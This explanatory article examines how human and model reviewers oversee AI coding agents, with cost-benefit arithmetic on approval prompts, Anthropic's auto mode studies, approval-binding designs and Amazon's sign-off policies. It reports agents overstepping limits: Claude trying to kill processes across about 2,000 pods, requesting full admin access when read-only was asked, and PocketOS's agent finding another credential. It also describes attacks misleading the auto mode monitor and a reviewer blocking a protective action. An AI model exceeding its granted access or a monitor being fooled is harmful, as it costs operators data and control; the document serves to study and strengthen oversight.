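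Other details limit the comparison between the companies. The attackers had optimised their attacks against an older Claude model, which made the attacks new to every model in the test. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards the companies build into theirs, so Anthropic advises reading the results as a measure of the underlying models. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

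The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. Less than three weeks later, he reported that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had found an attack on auto mode that by Rehberger's account worked 80% of the time. Willison later agreed with a reader that it wasn't prompt injection in the classic sense, because the model never followed planted instructions but was misled by its environment. The commissioned test had covered a different kind of attack, which may explain why auto mode had no failures in that test's 720 attempts but failed so often against Rehberger.

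In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked its command to do so. Stopping a program can look destructive out of context, but here letting it run was more dangerous. A reviewer that blocks when in doubt is therefore unsafe in cases where doing nothing is dangerous.

Trębacz and colleagues write that Codex's reviewer "could be misled" too, and OpenAI was working to fix the cases its testers had found. Rehberger and Willison conclude that anyone whose agent might attract an attacker should run it in a sandbox, restrict its network access and keep passwords and keys out of its reach. A misled reviewer can then approve only what the sandbox allows.

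## When review is worth its cost, and what reviewers catch

Even a reviewer that nobody has misled takes time, lets some dangerous actions through and blocks some harmless ones. A company has to weigh these drawbacks against the damage the reviewer prevents, and whether review is worthwhile depends on the kind of action.

### A rule for when to ask

Suppose an agent proposes an action that has a probability p of being harmful, and the harm would cost the company L. If the action runs without review, the company expects to lose p × L. A reviewer who stops a share d of harmful actions cuts that to p × (1 − d) × L. In return, the company pays c for the review. It also pays for mistakes, because the reviewer blocks a harmless action with probability f, the false alarm rate, and each wrong refusal costs W in delay and rework. Review pays when the total with it is lower than the total without it:

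c + p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × W < p × L

Rearranging gives:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × W

The left side is the average loss that one check prevents. The right side is the cost of the check plus the expected cost of wrong refusals.

Severity and reversibility both affect L, which is why the published schemes send severe and irreversible actions to review. But a large L doesn't make review worthwhile on its own. If a manager approves every request without reading it, d is zero and her review prevents no damage.

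### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic measured d for people and for a model in a study it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands.

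The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. If testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), hardly better than auto mode alone.

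Sampling error could shift the testers' 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The study's design is a larger source of doubt. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify a change to it. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a folder were deleted, and a developer with a week of her own work in that folder might read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study didn't cover cases where the danger depends on what the user had agreed to. Auto mode does worse on those cases, missing 17% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's earlier test, compared with 11% of the commands here.

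People can do better than 13.6%. In the approval-screen study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with a conventional prompt stopped 45% of the harmful requests, but harmful requests were so frequent that the volunteers had a reason to keep looking.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that rate is weak evidence of carelessness on its own. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands, so careful and careless users could both have approval rates near 97%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The study of testers makes carelessness a more likely explanation.

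Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They probably reject many because they want the work done another way, so the figure doesn't measure how often they catch danger, but it does suggest that they read the plans. A plan usually arrives before the work starts and describes it in words the user can follow, while a permission prompt may be the fortieth that day and show only a line of code. A company could therefore put more of its human review at the planning stage. It would still need to check actions later, because a plan to "remove unused branches" doesn't list the branches.

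Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In those sessions, d for human review is zero.

### Working through the rule

If one action in 1,000 of some kind is harmful and the harm costs $50,000 (both figures are invented), a reviewer as good as the testers saves 0.001 × 0.136 × $50,000, or $6.80 per check, and one as good as auto mode saves $44.50. The table subtracts $1 for each review and also shows the result if harmful actions are ten times rarer.

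| Chance of harm | Reviewer | Saved per check | After paying $1 for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Person, d = 13.6% | $6.80 | $5.80 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Classifier, d = 89% | $44.50 | $43.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Person, d = 13.6% | $0.68 | −$0.32 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Classifier, d = 89% | $4.45 | $3.45 |

At $100 an hour, 36 seconds of a reviewer's time costs one dollar. The volunteers in the approval-screen study took a median of 16 to 39 seconds per decision, so one dollar is about right for a quick human review, though it leaves out the cost of interrupting the reviewer's other work. One dollar is probably far too much for the classifier, which Anthropic describes as using a small number of extra tokens per action.

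Companies rarely know p, but they can calculate the value at which review breaks even. Ignoring wrong refusals, it is c / (d × L). For the human reviewer, that is one in 6,800, so the company only needs to judge whether more than one such action in 6,800 goes badly wrong. For a classifier that costs one cent per check, it is about one in 4.5 million, so almost any action with serious consequences would be worth checking.

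Wrong refusals change these results only slightly. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of real calls, so if each wrong refusal costs $20, they add 8 cents per check. Claude Code's users reject 3% of prompts, which would add 60 cents even if every rejection were a mistake. That matters in the third row of the table, where the person is already losing money, but not in the first.

Reducing the loss L can matter more than changing the reviewer. If the company introduces soft deletion and L falls from $50,000 to $500, the person saves 7 cents per check and the classifier 45 cents, even if one action in 1,000 is harmful. Neither check is then worth a dollar, so the company can reasonably let the agent delete records without review and log the deletions.

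The rule compares averages, which suits a company that can absorb an occasional $50,000 loss. A small company whose customer database is its whole business may not survive losing it even once. That company should require review of actions that could destroy the database, or bar the agent from taking them, even where the calculation shows that a check costs more than it saves.

### Needless prompts make the important ones less useful

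In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

With the invented figures above, a person's review of a risky action is worth $8.50 early in the session and $2.50 after 50 prompts. Suppose an agent asks for approval of 50 harmless-looking edits and then proposes five risky actions. Reviewing the edits costs $50 of the reviewer's time and lowers the value of each of the five later reviews by $6, or $30 in total. If one such edit in 10,000 would have done $10 of damage, reviewing all 50 prevents at most five cents of expected damage.

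The full cost of a low-tier prompt is therefore:

c + Δd × (p × L, added up over the later reviews)

Here Δd is how much one more prompt lowers the reviewer's detection rate. If the decline is steady, a fall of 12 percentage points over 50 prompts is 0.24 points per prompt. The five later reviews each have p × L of $50, so a needless prompt costs $1 plus 0.0024 × $250, or $1.60. A scheme that puts too many actions in its "ask" tier wastes the reviewer's time and weakens its most important reviews.

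The study doesn't establish that the prompts caused the decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking fastest all along. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers reached that point.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins. They found that 15 of the 21 products ask people to approve actions as they happen. They note that one request to Claude Code, such as reorganising the login code, can set off dozens of prompts. The resulting approval fatigue leads users to click "always allow", which permanently widens the agent's permissions. Only two of the products gave users any way to narrow those permissions again.

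### Putting a model in front of the person

A company can reduce the number of approval prompts and still keep human review if a classifier screens every action first. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. If the classifier catches 89% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest, it flags about 49 actions, of which about nine are harmful. A person who reviews only the flagged actions sees a harmful one in every five or six requests, instead of one in 1,000.

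If the reviewer can overrule the classifier, she will release most of the 40 false alarms, but she will also approve some of the nine harmful actions it flagged. If she approves as large a share of them as the volunteers in the approval-screen study did, the share of harmful actions that the classifier and reviewer together stop will fall from 89% to about 40% with a conventional prompt, or 67% with the best screen. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies with different people and tasks, but adding a human with the final say can clearly make a system less safe.

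Anthropic limits this risk by putting some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, in a category that auto mode is designed never to approve. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. AWS advises companies to monitor how many requests are waiting for a person. A growing queue is a sign that reviewers will soon start to hurry.

### The move to model reviewers

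Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, except for users who had set a different default. Customers on its Enterprise plan or using Claude through cloud providers still had to choose auto mode, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans.

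Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, from accounts that allow it to use their data. A model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, and that was at least as bad as deleting production data, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

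Those percentages are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose people ran 1,000 sessions in each mode and six in each did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the auto mode ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

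Anthropic gives examples of actions that auto mode has blocked inside the company. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs using hundreds of GPUs. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control. A tired person might approve mistakes like these, but the examples don't show how often the classifier catches them.

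Fewer interruptions may also help developers get more done. Anthropic reports that users who adopted auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Some of that gain could be due to who adopted it, because developers who already relied heavily on agents stood to benefit most from fewer prompts.

Some security executives at large companies also doubt the value of routine human approval. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, thinks people "are not terribly consistent" and that having a human in the loop isn't necessarily the gold standard.

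### When a named person should decide

Wang and colleagues argue that people remain necessary because some of the information a reviewer needs exists only in the user's head. When a user asks an agent to "fix this bug", the agent may not know that a customer demonstration starts in an hour, or that a colleague depends on the old behaviour. Even a more capable model can't work out a fact that nobody has recorded. They cite an experiment on software tasks with missing details, where letting the agent ask questions improved success by up to 74%.

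They also argue that an attacker who can mislead an agent may be able to use the same attacks on a model that reviews it. Rehberger's attack on auto mode supports this. But the approval-screen study showed that misleading context can fool people too, so the argument favours fixed rules more than human reviewers. Wang and colleagues similarly prefer users to state their limits directly. If a rule lets an agent read only one project folder, neither a human nor a model reviewer has to interpret anything.

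Their evidence from industry quickly became outdated. In April 2026, they found that none of the 21 products used a model to check actions against the user's intent, and treated this as a sign that companies had learned not to rely on models. Anthropic has since made auto mode, which checks whether an action fits what the user asked for, the default.

Accountability is a separate reason to name a person as reviewer. A company stays legally responsible for what its agent does, and after a serious mistake its customers, managers or a court may want someone to explain why the action seemed right. A reviewer who will have to give that explanation has a reason to read the request. This works only if she has time to read it and the authority to refuse it. An engineer who signs off 200 changes a day would be held responsible for decisions she hadn't really made.

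The rule also shows when careful human review is worth its cost. If an action has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $2 million loss, a glance that catches 13.6% of harmful actions saves $272 on average. If half an hour of study cost $50 and raised detection to 50%, it would save $1,000. The 50% is a guess, because no published test has measured how much harm a well-informed person catches in a few high-stakes requests. But detection would have to reach only about 16% to pay for the extra $49 over a glance. This is consistent with Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes by hand, which it has kept even with auto mode as the default.

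### What an approval has to be attached to

Careful review protects the company only if the agent then does what the reviewer approved. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents have separated approving an action from carrying it out. When a developer approved and merged a change on GitHub, she used her own login for both. Now an agent may hold the login that merges the change while a person reads it in another window, so the agent could merge without that person's approval.

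A log entry that reads "Alice approved" doesn't identify which version Alice saw, what evidence she had or which rules applied at the time. AWS advises companies to log each reviewer's identity, reason and time of decision. Those details would help an investigator afterwards, but logging them wouldn't by itself stop an agent from carrying out a different version from the one approved.

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose keeping the login for the risky action in a small program, which they call an adapter, and out of the agent's reach. Reviewers' decisions go into a record that the system can add to but not alter. Each entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the approved item, which changes if anyone edits the item. The adapter acts only if four conditions hold:

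1. The run passed through the approval that this kind of action requires. An approval on a different branch of the workflow doesn't count.
2. The reviewer decided under the version of the policy, and with the earlier decisions on record, that the system fixed when the run began.
3. The item about to run has the same hash as the approved one. If the reviewer edited it, the record holds the original, the edit and the result, and only the result can run.
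4. If the approval comes from an earlier decision, the circumstances match, the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid, and the system writes a new entry that points back to the original. If it comes from an automatic rule, the checks that the rule depends on have passed.

Suppose the manager of the online shop approves a list of 14 inactive accounts for deletion. Five minutes later the agent rebuilds the list, this time with 15 accounts. The hash no longer matches, so the adapter refuses the deletion and the manager gets a new request. But if the list stays the same and one of the 14 customers places an order in those five minutes, the hash still matches, so the design doesn't catch every stale approval.

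#### Reusing an earlier approval

The fourth condition concerns the "don't ask again" problem. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested it on 271,035 recorded human decisions about agents' code changes, machine translations awaiting publication and suggestions in a writing tool. For each type, they worked out how many reviews the system could have skipped by reusing an earlier decision on matching material. They then added automatic rules, such as approving changes that touch only documentation. They also measured the share of all decisions in which the result would have differed from the person's decision.

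| Type of review | Decisions | Skipped by reuse | Different result | Skipped by reuse and rules | Different result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Machine translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

For code changes, reusing an earlier review decision was nearly always right but almost never possible, because the same change to the same project with the same test results hardly ever occurs twice. "Don't ask again" for shell commands avoids far more prompts, but only because it treats very different commands as the same.

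The translation results show how a sensible rule can fail. The rule skipped review for short passages on low-risk subjects if they passed automatic checks of vocabulary and structure. In about 63% of the reviews it skipped, a person had decided differently, often by smoothing awkward wording or moving a misplaced phrase, which the checks couldn't detect. A disagreement isn't always an error by the rule, since an editor may change a passage that was already acceptable. Few of these edits would prevent serious harm.

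The test doesn't show that the design makes live systems safer. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the check for missing approvals on 999 artificial workflows. They also reconstructed old records, but those contained no proof of the reviewers' authority. They didn't compare the design with an approval system that a company already uses. A valid record shows only that someone approved that exact action, and the approval may have been a mistake. The design can stop an agent from skipping review, but it doesn't change d.

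It also fails if the agent can find another login. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor usually run commands where they can reach the user's own credentials. An adapter guarding one token would not have stopped PocketOS's agent, which found a different one.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

A reported policy at Amazon shows how hard it is to choose which changes need a named approver. In March 2026, four serious incidents hit the company's shopping site within a week, and one kept customers from checking out for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, citing the Financial Times). The newspaper also reported an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, who reportedly planned to require sign-off from more senior engineers on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers (Rogelberg, 2026,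 *Proceed with caution*). The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* described the requirement as already in force.

Amazon has publicly denied a newspaper's claim that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions of an internal document, the original listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them.

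NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a second measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers who change these systems must have two people review the work, use an internal tool for documentation and approval, and pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". As reported, the measure depends on which system the engineer is changing, whether or not an AI tool helped, so it doesn't contradict the denial.

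The disputed sign-off would select changes by p in the rule for asking, on the assumption that junior engineers with AI tools make more mistakes. None of the reports gives failure rates by seniority or tool to support this. The reset selects changes by L, which Amazon can estimate much more easily because it knows which systems take orders. According to the internal documents that NDTV describes, Amazon lost 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million in one on 5 March.

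Senior sign-off would also take a lot of time. Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, told Rogelberg that AI tools produce more code faster and can disrupt the way companies check it. If a senior engineer spent 20 minutes on each change and her team submitted 15 a day, sign-offs would take five hours a day. She would be under pressure to skim, which lowers d. She might have recognised that the wiki page was outdated, which a model reviewer could fail to know, or she might have trusted the page too. Amazon attributes that incident to its systems letting one team's error spread further than it should have. Fixing that reduces L for every later mistake, whoever reviews the change.

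According to the internal documents, Amazon's 5 March outage resulted from a production change that someone deployed without going through the company's formal documentation and approval process. Requiring a second reviewer doesn't help when a change skips review entirely, so the deployment system itself has to refuse any change without an approval.
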